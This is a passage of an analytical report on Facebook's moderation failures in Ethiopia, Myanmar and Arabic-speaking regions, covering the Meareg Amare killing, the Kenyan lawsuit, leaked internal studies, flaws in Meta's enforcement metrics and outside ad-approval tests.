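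Some of this is certainly true, since Meta had both an Amharic classifier and Amharic-speaking moderators by the time of the Raya Kobo case in 2021. That seems to conflict with the Council on Foreign Relations' claim that Facebook still lacked hate speech classifiers for Ethiopia in late 2021, though the claim may rest on documents from earlier in the rollout. It also seems to conflict with what sources close to Meta told Crisis Group, that the company hired moderators familiar with at least two Ethiopian languages only in 2022, though perhaps they meant people who could each read more than one.

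The number of reviewers is just as uncertain. In *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* (Goldberg, 2026), Martha Dark of Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports lawsuits against technology companies, says Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia in late 2021, covering three of the country's 86 languages. With seven million users, this would be one moderator for every 280,000 users, close to the ratio in Myanmar in June 2018. The Continent, a South African publication, used Haugen's documents to arrive at one moderator for every 64,000 Ethiopians. If that means users, it implies about 110 moderators, four times Foxglove's number. Foxglove supports one of the parties and Meta has published no count, so neither figure deserves much confidence. The lower figure of five that sometimes appears counts people at two fact-checking organisations that worked with Facebook, not Facebook's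 moderators.

The leaked documents also describe "network-based moderation", which Facebook built partly because it needs little understanding of a post's language. The method looks for patterns resembling those around content that the company has already judged objectionable, and employees pushed to use it in countries like Ethiopia. The Myanmar military's network of pages showed that the idea is reasonable, but the method was still experimental, and Facebook has disclosed little about how well it worked. It also needs examples that somebody has judged correctly, and there would have been few of those in Amharic and Oromo.

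Removing a post did not always stop its text from circulating. In October 2021 Dejene Assefa, an activist with more than 120,000 followers, called on people to take up arms against Tigrayans, including neighbours they had grown up with. Users shared the post more than 900 times before Facebook took it down, and the Council on Foreign Relations found the same words still circulating in other posts. Finding copies of a known text is one of the easiest moderation tasks to automate, because software can match the words without interpreting the language.

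### What happened to the alerts

Meta runs a "trusted partner" program that lets selected civil society groups report harmful posts to the company through a dedicated channel. The program resembles the informal arrangement in Myanmar, where activists emailed whichever employee they knew, but in principle it is a clear improvement. The partners can read the posts and know the country, so they can supply the judgment that the company lacks.

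For its 2023 report *A death sentence for my father*, Amnesty interviewed people who had tried to alert Meta during the war. One partner, whom Amnesty calls Gelila, said that Meta's staff were "extremely slow in reacting to things" and that their standards were far removed from what was happening in Ethiopia. Another partner, whose account Gathimba repeats, recalled that when they asked whether it wouldn't be better to take down a post that could hurt people than to leave it up, Facebook employees answered that they were not "arbiters of truth".

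Meta had some reason to be reluctant to judge whether posts were true. Crisis Group, a former Meta partner, points out that during a war in a country with few independent news organisations, it is very hard to tell an unconfirmed report of an atrocity from an invented one. Removing an unconfirmed report could silence a warning that civilians need. More Amharic speakers would not have solved this, since a fluent reader in Nairobi would often have had no way to check the facts either. But reviewers can identify many dangerous posts without checking whether the claims in them are true. For example, they can see that a post publishes a man's home address and calls him a traitor without investigating the accusation.

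Several people told Amnesty they had come to feel that reporting anything was pointless. This hurts the company as well as the users. When the company ignores reports, people send fewer, so an overseer who cannot read the language and relies on report counts will think the problem is shrinking.

The people interviewed had reason to be angry, and their accounts cannot establish how often Meta ignored an alert or how long it took to respond on average. Meta disputed Amnesty's findings. It could answer the partners' complaint by publishing its response time for each alert from Ethiopia.

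### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Amhara, where he had lived for about 40 years. On 9 and 10 October 2021, a Facebook page with 50,000 followers, "BDU STAFF", published two posts about him. They showed his picture, gave his home address and accused him of corruption and of supporting the TPLF. His family denies the accusations. According to Goldberg, the second post urged readers to "drink his blood", and some users wrote that the claims were false. Others complained that the posts would only warn him, and wanted people to act quickly.

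His son, Abrham Meareg, saw the posts and reported them to Facebook several times. On 3 November armed men followed the professor home from the university and shot him at his gate. Eyewitnesses told Abrham that the attackers forbade neighbours to help his father and repeated accusations from the posts. The Bahir Dar branch of the Ethiopian Human Rights Commission corroborated their accounts. On 11 November, eight days after the killing and 33 days after the first post, Facebook replied that the posts had broken its rules and that it had removed them.

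The link between these posts and this death is closer than any in the reports from Myanmar. The posts named the victim and disclosed where he lived, and the killers apparently echoed them. But the killers might have heard the same rumours elsewhere, since the accusations concerned a well-known man at a local university. Facebook's part in the delay is much less doubtful. It had 25 days to act before the killing, and once it had reviewed the posts properly, it agreed that they should come down.

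It is less clear that language was the obstacle. Facebook's contractor had moderators in Nairobi who reviewed posts in Amharic. They may never have opened Abrham's reports, because software ranked the reports too low or closed them automatically. Or a moderator may have opened them and misjudged the posts, as two Urdu speakers misjudged the newspaper's post in Hyderabad. The public record does not show which happened, and each would call for a different remedy.

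Other Ethiopian civilians have also blamed Facebook posts for the deaths of relatives. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *£2bn Meta court case over Ethiopian hate speech clears legal hurdle* (2025) cites the Bureau's earlier reporting on them with The Observer.

### The case in Kenya

On 14 December 2022 Abrham Meareg sued Meta in the High Court of Kenya. He filed the case there because Facebook's contractor in Nairobi moderated posts from much of Africa. Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, joined the petition. Fisseha is an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty in Kenya, and Facebook posts had falsely called him a TPLF agent. The petitioners argue that Facebook's algorithm recommended incitement and hate speech to users, that Meta failed to take such posts down, and that it treated African users worse than users elsewhere. Their demands include an apology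 and two funds for victims totalling 300 billion Kenyan shillings, which Crisis Group put at about $2.4 billion.

Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events took place in Ethiopia, that its contractor had stopped moderating there in March 2023, and that users agree in Facebook's terms of service to bring disputes in California. On 3 April 2025 the High Court of Kenya refused. In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), it held that decisions by moderators in Kenya could affect human rights beyond the country's borders, and that a Kenyan court could properly hear the matter. The judge also referred the case to the Chief Justice, who is to appoint a bench of at least three judges to hear it.

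The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true, and neither did the Ninth Circuit in the Rohingya refugees' case. Kenyan courts strike out a claim at this stage only if it is plainly hopeless, and the judge found that the two sides disagreed on facts that only a trial could settle. The American judges found that the law barred the refugees' claims, but the Kenyan court listed platforms' liability for harm caused by their AI systems among the questions the larger bench should answer.

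Meta then took the question of jurisdiction to Kenya's Court of Appeal. In *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*, from the summer of 2026, Foxglove expected a result within months, but Dark was still waiting for one in mid-October. The April 2025 decision therefore remained the main ruling in the case. The High Court was due to hear Meta again on 12 November 2026, on its objections to new evidence the petitioners wanted to add. By then, Gathimba reports, the truce in Tigray had collapsed.

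### Ranking or reading?

In 2018 Facebook reorganised its news feed around a measure called "meaningful social interactions", which favoured posts that software predicted people would react to, comment on or share. Amnesty argues that inflammatory posts attract the most attention, so a feed built to maximise engagement will spread them furthest. Haugen made the same case to the US Senate in October 2021, saying that Facebook's engagement-based algorithms were "literally fanning ethnic violence".

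If they are right, a shortage of Amharic readers was more of a symptom than a cause. Even if Facebook had hired hundreds of them, they would have been removing posts that its own software had already shown to thousands of people. The solution would have been to change the ranking, which a company can do without reading Amharic. For instance, it can limit how far posts in any language spread through resharing.

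Amnesty's best evidence is that Facebook had such measures and was reluctant to use them. A leaked document from 2021 suggests that Mark Zuckerberg personally stopped the company from applying some of them in high-risk countries such as Ethiopia, because they might have lowered MSI. The petitioners in Kenya ask for at least the emergency steps that Facebook took after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, according to the Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder*. A company that can't read a language has more reason to slow the spread of posts in it, but Facebook seems to have done less of this in Ethiopia than in the United States.

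The case of Meareg Amare also suggests how ranking could go wrong. Some comments under the posts defended him. Software that ranks posts by their number of comments would have treated both defences and threats as reasons to show the posts to more people. We don't know whether this happened. The page had 50,000 followers, so many people in Bahir Dar might have seen the posts even if the feed had simply shown the newest first.

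On the other reading, ranking does spread inflammatory posts, but it did most of its damage where nothing could detect the harm. Ranking works in every language because it needs only clicks and comments. Moderation depends on classifiers and reviewers, which were weak or missing in Ethiopia. A post that provokes a furious argument is therefore promoted in both English and Oromo, but only the English post has a chance of being held back.

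Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a group of hateful posts would get 100 views in a feed that showed the newest posts first, and ranking raises this to 300. Classifiers and reviewers prevent 80% of those views in English, leaving 60, but none in Amharic. Turning off the ranking would then reduce views by 40 in English and 200 in Amharic. Raising Amharic detection to the English standard would reduce Amharic views by 240. But if detection in Amharic could prevent at most half the views, improving it would reduce them by only 150, and turning off the ranking would be the better remedy.

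Because the effects of ranking and weak detection multiply, it makes little sense to divide the blame between them. It is more useful to ask which change would have prevented more harm, which depends on how much ranking adds and how good detection could have become in the time available. Haugen's testimony covers both causes, since she also told the Senate that Facebook's lack of investment in Ethiopia had let harmful posts spread widely. The petition asks for both changes to the algorithm and more moderators.

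The second reading is more plausible on present evidence, though not by a wide margin. It explains why one ranking system could be more dangerous in some countries than in others. But a country at war also has more incitement to spread, which would produce a similar pattern even if detection made little difference. The failure to act on reports of the posts about Meareg Amare is well documented, unlike the effect of ranking on those posts. A competent reviewer who opened the first report on 9 October could have taken the first post down that day.

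The argument matters for AI oversight because Facebook's feed could spread threats that reviewers were unable to read. It chose which posts to show people by a measure on which threats could score well. An overseer of such a system needs to know what it rewards as well as what it produces.

### What would settle the dispute

Facebook's records of who saw each post, and why, would be the most direct evidence. They would show how many people saw the posts about Meareg Amare because they followed the page, and how many because the feed had moved the posts up. Amnesty's documents and interviews are good evidence of how the company designed its feed and what its staff feared, but they don't show how many people saw the posts for each reason.

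An even better test would be an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ordered by time, left the others with the ranked feed, and had native speakers label a sample of what each group saw. If ranking causes most of the harm by itself, the ranked feed should contain far more hateful posts than the time-ordered feed in both English and Amharic. If ranking is so dangerous because detection is missing, the gap should be much wider in Amharic than in English.

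Meta started detecting hate speech in different Ethiopian languages at different times, which allows a rougher test. If hateful posts became rarer in people's feeds soon after each language got its classifier, while the ranking stayed the same, that would support the explanation based on detection. The test would have to account for the war, which was also changing from month to month.

Outsiders can do almost none of this. They can collect public posts that are still online and count the comments, but they cannot see how many people viewed a post or how the ranking software treated it, and the worst posts may be gone. They have tested Facebook's detection with advertisements in Amharic, but advertisers pay for their audience, so these tests reveal little about how the feed treats ordinary posts. Haugen's documents have been public on fbarchive.org since October 2023, according to Nothias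 in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. One departing employee selected them, and they stop in 2021, just as Meta says its improvements were getting under way.

The Oversight Board has had little more success getting information from Meta. In December 2021 it called for an independent assessment of how Meta's moderation performed in countries in conflict. Meta replied that its own review was sufficient and that it could not publish that review for safety and privacy reasons. Crisis Group found that the Board could not confirm how many moderators Meta had hired for Ethiopia or how many posts the company had taken down.

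A trial in Nairobi may be the most likely way for the records to become public, since the petitioners could ask for them and the judges could draw conclusions if Meta refused. Meta has already told the High Court that nobody could carry out orders about its algorithm or its moderation in Kenya.

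## What Meta's own records and commissioned reviews show

The documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook cover many countries besides Ethiopia. Seventeen American news organisations read redacted copies and published stories about them in October 2021. Many of the documents are employee studies of how well the company moderated languages other than English. In September 2022, Meta also published a review it had commissioned of its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021.

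These studies used data that outsiders lack, including some of Facebook's own checks on its decisions. They show both under-enforcement and over-enforcement, sometimes in the same language during the same crisis.

### Half-supported languages

In 2021 Facebook offered its service in more than 110 languages. It had reviewers for more than 70 and had translated its rules into 50, according to WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*. These totals don't show where coverage within a language was partial. In the leaked documents, employees described languages, including Amharic and Oromo, in which one part of the system worked and the next was missing.

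India was Facebook's largest market, with more than 400 million users across its services. Iyengar's *Facebook has language blind spots around the world* quotes an internal presentation on anti-Muslim hate speech there. Facebook's researchers wrote that because the company had no classifiers for Hindi or Bengali, "much of this content is never flagged or actioned". More than 600 million people speak the two languages. A spokesperson replied that Facebook had added a hate speech classifier for Hindi in 2018 and one for Bengali in 2020. The presentation may be older than the classifiers, or the researchers may have thought them too weak to mention. The problem seems to have continued after both were added. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that in March 2021 employees were still debating whether the company could clamp down on anti-Muslim posts from the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a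 Hindu nationalist group close to the prime minister, though political caution may explain that debate as well as language does.

Afghan users could not easily report what the software missed. Around the start of 2021, employees found that Facebook had not translated its rules into Pashto or Dari, the country's two main languages, and had only partly translated its reporting forms. A Pashto speaker reporting hate speech had to choose among subcategories mostly in English, under a Pashto heading that one employee thought was a mistranslation of "hate speech". Few Afghans read English. AP adds that Facebook had no list of Afghan slurs, so it could not build filters to catch even the worst posts. Activists had complained about the English menus in Myanmar several years earlier.

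The gap in Tagalog was different because the missed posts were pleas for help. Many Filipinos are domestic workers in the Middle East, and some used Facebook to report abuse by their employers. Engineers struggled to find these reports because the company could not flag words in Tagalog.

The press accounts give less detail about Burmese. According to AP, internal reports confirmed that Facebook had failed to stop hate speech against the Rohingya. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the company never revealed which of Myanmar's dialects its moderators covered. In 2021 Myanmar was one of ten countries in the top tier of Facebook's list of places at risk of violence. WIRED reports that in four of the ten, Facebook lacked staff with expertise in the country and its languages.

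Some of these problems were cheap to fix. In a 2019 document, employees estimated that training a hate speech classifier properly for one market takes 4,000 human reviews a day. Asked whether the number would fall as the software improved, one employee said no, because the algorithms were like schoolchildren who "need teachers (human reviewers) to grow". If each reviewer handled 200 posts a day, far fewer than Facebook's former reviewers described handling in Myanmar, each market would need 20 reviewers. AI systems have improved a lot since 2019 and may now need fewer examples. But Facebook's staff knew in 2019 roughly how much human review a working classifier required, and the company made a profit of $29 billion the following year.

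### Two disputed figures for Arabic

Arabic was the third most common language on Facebook, so the company had a strong commercial reason to understand it well. It had a classifier and hundreds of millions of potential users to learn from. The company struggled because the label "Arabic" covers about thirty dialects. According to an internal study, Arabic is "a family of languages", many of them mutually incomprehensible.

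Most Arabic reviewers worked for contractors in Casablanca, and others worked in Essen, Germany. The contractors hired locally because of visa rules, and speakers of Yemeni, Libyan and Gulf dialects were scarce or absent. An internal survey of the Casablanca office had nevertheless indicated that its staff could handle every dialect. The study rejects this claim, while acknowledging that the office was under pressure to make it. A company that cannot read a language has to rely on its reviewers to report whether they can.

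According to the best-known figure from the leaks, Facebook wrongly flagged Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. AP attributes the errors to moderators, while WIRED attributes them to algorithms and identifies the source as a December 2020 review of moderation in the Middle East and North Africa. WIRED's version is probably right, because it is more specific and AP itself quotes a document describing "a lot of false positives" from automated filters. Facebook told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that it had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

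The outlets are also vague about what the 77% is a percentage of. AP's sentence literally means that moderators flagged 77% of inoffensive Arabic posts, which would have made Facebook nearly unusable in Arabic. The figure makes sense only as a share of flagged posts, meaning that 77 of every 100 posts the software marked as terrorist content were harmless. WIRED misleadingly calls this worse than a coin flip. If one Arabic post in 1,000 promotes terrorism, someone who picked posts at random would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so software that is right 23% of the time does 230 times better than chance. Such software could be useful for choosing posts for a fluent reviewer to read, but it would be terrible for deciding which posts to delete, and a reviewer who only half understands the dialect may not be much of a safeguard.

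In 2020 Facebook stopped Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service, from livestreaming because of a 2017 post in Egyptian Arabic that criticised a conservative Muslim cleric. Software had flagged the post as promoting terrorism, and human reviewers agreed. An internal investigation later found that reviewers had misjudged 90% of a set of his posts. Facebook trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so the software may have learned the reviewers' mistakes, and agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

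AP reports that Facebook admitted error in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. WIRED gives what looks like the same statistic but applies it to advertisers, reporting that nearly half of the owners who appealed the disabling of their advertising accounts were in the right. If WIRED is correct, the figure does not cover ordinary posts. Even if AP is correct, the figure cannot give an overall error rate, because people who know they broke a rule are less likely to appeal. If Facebook removed 1,000 posts, users appealed 100 and Facebook conceded 48, the true number of mistakes could be anywhere from 48 to 948, depending on how many of the 900 unappealed removals were wrong.

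The leaks show that Facebook's staff believed the company wrongly removed Arabic posts very often. One of them wrote, "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic." The leaks do not establish how often this happened.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In September 2021, the Oversight Board asked for an independent examination of Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew after reviewers wrongly removed an Egyptian user's repost of an Al Jazeera report. Meta hired BSR, the consultancy that had reviewed its conduct in Myanmar. BSR focused on May 2021, when evictions in East Jerusalem and a police raid on the Al-Aqsa Mosque led to Hamas rocket fire and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. It interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, examined individual cases, and had access to internal data.

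Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none that worked for Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. Meta found potential violations on its own far more often in Arabic than in Hebrew, and staff told BSR that more Hebrew posts stayed up that should have come down. In Arabic the larger problem was wrongful removal, which BSR found to be more common per user than in Hebrew, after adjusting for the different numbers of speakers in Israel and Palestine.

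The contrast suggests that the two kinds of error can have different technical causes. A company with no classifier mostly fails to notice posts, while a poor classifier leads it to notice many posts and misjudge them. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because the dialect is less common and partly because it was trained on decisions by reviewers who lacked the language and cultural knowledge to judge such posts. The few reviewers of Hebrew posts were fluent and likely to know the context.

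BSR also thought that Meta might have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. It raised this as a possible cause for Meta to investigate and did not count the misrouted posts. The leaked study's account of Casablanca makes the suspicion credible. On peak days, up to ten times the usual number of cases arrived, so Meta would have had too few reviewers even if it had routed every post correctly.

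Meta also left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, and wrongly removed some Israelis' posts or restricted their accounts. Outside the region, groups that track antisemitism recorded clear violations that Meta never removed. Some were in small European languages in which the people setting Meta's policies had too little expertise.

Language doesn't explain the whole difference. Meta bans praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which draws on American terrorist designations. Hamas is on the list and governs Gaza, and the rule made no exception for praising what Hamas does as a government. Even a fluent reviewer would have removed political posts by Palestinians that had few equivalents in Israel. BSR also lacked data on how often people broke the rules in each language, which a fair comparison would need.

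An employee of a contractor mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. No reader of Arabic seems to have checked the addition. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to discuss Al Aqsa, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which police had entered days earlier. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta explained it the next day. Anyone familiar with the region would have noticed the problem immediately, but Meta's process let a contractor block a term without approval from an employee who knew the subject.

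Most mistakes were less visible and did more lasting damage. When Meta removes a post, it may also give the user a strike, a mark against the account. As strikes add up, they bring penalties that can make the account harder to find or its posts less visible. Strikes for praising dangerous organisations carry some of the heaviest penalties. Meta cancels a false strike only after a successful appeal, so users who never appealed kept theirs. Meta did not tell people when it made their posts less visible, so some could not have known there was anything left to appeal.

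Many Palestinians complained in those weeks that their posts were reaching far fewer people. BSR found three possible explanations: penalties from strikes, a temporary limit on all repeatedly reshared posts in the area, whatever they contained, and two Instagram faults that affected users worldwide. Neither a user in Gaza nor a journalist could tell these apart. Critics wanted Facebook to use the same kind of reshare limit in Ethiopia, and it also slows legitimate news from a war.

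BSR warned that the data Meta had shared did not meet the standard for detailed publication, and that under-enforcement is harder to measure than over-enforcement. Meta had no specific metric for under-enforcement. BSR still concluded that the company's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination, though it found no evidence that anyone at Meta had intended this. Meta was paying for the review, and a reviewer hoping to please it would probably have described the outcome more gently.

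### How Meta answered the 21 recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) committed to implementing ten and partly implementing four, and was assessing whether another six were feasible. It declined one, a proposal to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. Meta said in a footnote that its response did not amount to accepting BSR's findings.

Meta's concrete changes included launching a Hebrew classifier and requiring contractors to submit proposed keywords to internal experts for approval. It had also begun experimenting with software to identify Arabic dialects so that posts could go to the right reviewers. Routing posts by dialect, probably the most important change for Arabic speakers, was among the six proposals Meta was still assessing.

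Meta's reply to recommendation 17 was less convincing. BSR had asked for a structure or team to assess both over-enforcement and under-enforcement systematically during a crisis. Meta said it was implementing this, and explained that it monitors removals and appeals and may set up an operations centre. Removals and appeals mostly show over-enforcement. Meta said its teams watch for under-enforcement too, but did not explain how. The obvious method is to have native speakers read a random sample of posts, including posts that nobody flagged.

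### Two languages with the same proactive rate

Facebook's public figures looked excellent in the months when employees were writing many of these documents. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021) reported 31.5 million removals of hate speech in three months and a proactive rate of over 97%, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure.

Meta's *Proactive rate* gives a formula that divides by the number of posts the company acted on, not the number that broke its rules. Suppose people write 1,000 violating posts in each of two languages, and Facebook removes every one that software detects or users report.

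| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Found first by software | 798 | 57 |
| Found first by users | 42 | 3 |
| Removed | 840 | 60 |
| Proactive rate | 95% | 95% |
| Left up | 160 (16%) | 940 (94%) |

In both languages, software found 95% of the posts that Facebook removed, but it found about 80% of all violating posts in language A and under 6% in language B. The published rate doesn't show this difference because it leaves out the violating posts that were missed, including 940 in language B, which can't be counted until someone finds them.

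The proactive rate can even fall when moderation improves and rise when it gets worse. If Facebook translated its reporting forms into language B and users then reported 203 violating posts instead of three, it would remove 260 posts rather than 60, but the rate would fall from 95% to 22%. If the software in B instead wrongly deleted 100 harmless posts, the rate would rise to 98%, because the formula counts every post the company acts on, rightly or wrongly. An overseer who rewarded a team for a high rate would therefore reward it for neglecting user reports and removing harmless posts.

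The example also shows how a 97% proactive rate could be compatible with another claim in the leaks. In a farewell post, a data scientist who had worked on violence and incitement estimated that Facebook removed less than 5% of the hate speech on its platform. This was one person's estimate, and the total amount of hate speech on the platform worldwide is very hard to know.

In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), the company's vice president of integrity, conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Rosen said that people should judge Facebook by prevalence, the share of everything users view that breaks a rule. For hate speech this was 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, about half of what it had been three quarters earlier. Rosen also pointed out that Facebook has tools other than removal. When its software classifies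 a post as possible but not certain hate speech, Facebook may show the post to fewer people instead of deleting it.

Prevalence is a much better measure, because it is based on what people see rather than what the company removes. It has two weaknesses for small languages. The first is that a worldwide average can hide high rates in those languages. Suppose hate speech makes up 0.03% of views in the languages that account for 98% of Facebook's traffic, and 1% of views in the remaining languages. The worldwide figure would be 0.049%, which rounds to the number Facebook published, even though users of the smaller languages would see hate speech 33 times as often. BSR's review indicates that Meta had prevalence data for whole language markets such as Arabic, though not for individual countries, so it could have published at least some of these figures. WIRED reports that it disclosed no patterns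 by country or language.

The second weakness is that people have to label the sample, and a labeler who doesn't understand a dialect will mark some threats as harmless, which lowers measured prevalence. Meta has since confirmed that its results depend on the labelers. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported higher prevalence of nudity, graphic violence and bullying on Facebook, largely because Meta had improved reviewers' training and workflows. Training could have a much larger effect on how reviewers label sarcasm in Libyan Arabic, which is harder to judge than nudity.

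### The change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would concentrate on illegal content and the most serious violations. For less severe violations, the company would rely more on user reports before acting. It also rewrote its hate speech rules, now called rules on hateful conduct, to allow some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people it had previously banned, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

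Meta's reason was that it was removing too many legitimate posts. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those might have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and required more certainty before removing a post, and sometimes more than one layer of review. By its own count, this halved mistakes in the United States within months, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

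The leaked studies of Arabic make this reason worth taking seriously. Automated removal did silence people who had broken no rule, and Palestinians had been asking Meta for years to stop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, but objected to how selectively Meta had loosened the rules, particularly to allow more speech against LGBTQ people (EFF, 2025).

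The effect on removals was very large. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) uses Meta's transparency reports to show that Facebook's removals for hateful conduct fell by about 80%, from 12.2 million items in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. The proactive rate dropped from 95% to between 66% and 74%. Removals for violence and incitement, the category that matters most in a place like Ethiopia, fell even more steeply, from 11.5 million to 1.4 million. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 also shows declines in removals and proactive rates across a range of policies, which Meta attributes partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

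Together, the totals and the rates show that nearly all of the fall was in automated detection. In late 2024, software found about 11.6 million of the hateful items that Facebook removed, and user reports led to about 0.6 million removals. A year later, software found between 1.7 and 1.9 million, and user reports accounted for roughly 0.7 to 0.9 million, which made up for very little of the fall.

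Fewer mistakes can explain only part of the fall in removals, unless the error rate for hateful conduct was far higher than usual. If one or two in ten of the 12.2 million removals in late 2024 were wrong, Meta made at most 2.4 million mistakes, but removals fell by 9.7 million. Mistakes could explain the whole fall only if about 80% of those removals were wrong. The looser rules must explain some of the rest, since posts that Meta now allows no longer count. Removals had also been declining for years, from 31.5 million in one quarter of 2021 to about six million a quarter in late 2024. A count of removals can fall because users behave better, because the company makes fewer errors, or because it has stopped looking for violations.

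Meta has some evidence that little harm resulted. A spokesperson told AFP that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". If that is right, many of the posts that software used to delete probably had few viewers, and removing them achieved little. But prevalence counts only what the current rules forbid, so loosening the rules automatically lowers it. AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) also reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a rise in threats and racist abuse against American politicians after the change. Both findings could be true, since comments on politicians' posts are a tiny share of what people see on Facebook. Meta conceded in August 2025 that its effort to reduce mistakes had increased the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook.

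None of this shows what happened in any particular language. Turning down a classifier may have done more good than harm where it had mostly been deleting harmless posts, as the leaked figure suggests for Arabic. But if the classifier worked fairly well and people rarely report posts, the new policy removed the better of the two checks. Meta halved its mistakes in the United States first and has not published a comparable before-and-after figure for anywhere else.

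Meta now publishes a worldwide figure for "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives this as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta deserves credit for publishing it, since for years it reported how much it removed but not how often it was wrong. Like the proactive rate, however, precision is a global average and leaves out the posts Meta missed. If 2% of Facebook's removals were in a language where only 23% of them were correct, the other 98% would need a precision of only 92.4% to produce the published 91%.

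Meta is also changing who judges the samples. It said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that AI tools would help measure prevalence from its next reports onward. These tools may well read many languages better than the reviewers in Casablanca read Yemeni Arabic, and they make it affordable to sample far more posts. But Meta is also moving its enforcement to large language models. If the model that measures prevalence misreads the same slang as the model that removes posts, both will miss the same threats, and Meta will count views of those threats as views of content that broke no rule.

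## Tests run from outside the company

Meta's published figures leave out violations that Meta did not find. People outside the company who can read the language can test for such failures by choosing material they know breaks the rules, recording what the platform does with it, and counting how often moderation fails. Campaign groups and researchers have done this with advertisements written for the test and with posts that other people had already published.

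Global Witness, a campaign group in London, ran most of the advertisement tests, and its *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023) explains the method. Platforms review an ad before it runs, and advertisers can schedule it for a later date. The testers submit an ad that plainly breaks the rules, wait for the decision, and delete the ad before anybody sees it. To run the same test with an ordinary post, they would have to publish incitement and see how long it stayed up.

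### Burmese and Amharic

In March 2022 the group took eight examples of hate speech against the Rohingya from the UN fact-finding mission's report and submitted them to Facebook as ads in Burmese. Some called for killing, and others compared the Rohingya to animals. Facebook approved all eight, according to Progressive Voice's reprint of the group's findings, *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (2022). By then Facebook had employed dozens of Burmese-speaking reviewers for almost four years.

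The Amharic test followed later that year, during the war in Ethiopia. Global Witness' *‘Now is the time to kill’* describes 12 hate speech ads, four each against Amharas, Oromos and Tigrayans. Some demanded that people be killed or starved, and none used coded language. Facebook approved all 12. A Meta spokesperson conceded that the ads "shouldn't have been approved in the first place". A week later the testers submitted two more, and Facebook approved both within hours. Meta had enough time that week to have an Amharic speaker look at incoming ads, though not to rebuild a classifier.

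Meta has objected to the small samples in such tests. Rosie Sharpe, who worked on the Burmese test, told the Associated Press, "I accept the point that eight isn't a very big number" (UNB carried the story). But small samples can rule out a good system. If Facebook had been rejecting 30% of such ads, the chance of all eight getting through would have been 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%. Even with a 20% rejection rate, all 14 Amharic ads would have gotten through only about 4% of the time. These calculations treat the ads as random draws, which they weren't, but the testers picked blatant examples, which should have made rejections more likely.

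The result is harder to apply to ordinary posts. Meta says it holds ads to an "even stricter" standard, so Global Witness infers that its systems would miss even more hate speech in posts. The Amharic sample suggests the opposite. All 12 texts came from real Facebook posts that monitoring groups had reported, and seven of those posts were gone by the time of the test. The texts were less likely to stay up as posts than to be approved as ads, probably because people had complained about the posts. An ad test mostly measures the screening before publication, which relies on software. Meta says it may also review ads after they go live, but nobody can test that without running the ad.

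Even so, Facebook approved several texts that had already disappeared from its site. The testers submitted them as images of text on a plain background, so the software had to extract the words before matching them, but extracting words from such images is routine.

### The English ads did little better

Facebook mostly failed to catch similar material in English too, which weakens these results as evidence that its systems could not read Burmese or Amharic. The table shows how many ads Facebook approved in tests that used hate speech or threats. The Irish result comes from The Irish Times' *Hateful ads submitted to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved by platforms* (2023), and the South African results come from Global Witness (2023) and a second test it ran that December.

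| Test | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 2022 | – | Burmese 8 of 8 |
| Ethiopia, 2022 | – | Amharic 14 of 14 |
| Kenya, 2022 | 10 of 10 | Swahili 10 of 10 |
| United States, 2022 | 9 of 10 | Spanish 6 of 10 |
| Ireland, 2023 | 8 of 10 | – |
| South Africa, June 2023 | 9 of 10 | Afrikaans 9 of 10, Xhosa 9 of 9, Zulu 9 of 9 |
| South Africa, December 2023 | 10 of 10 | Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, 10 of 10 each |

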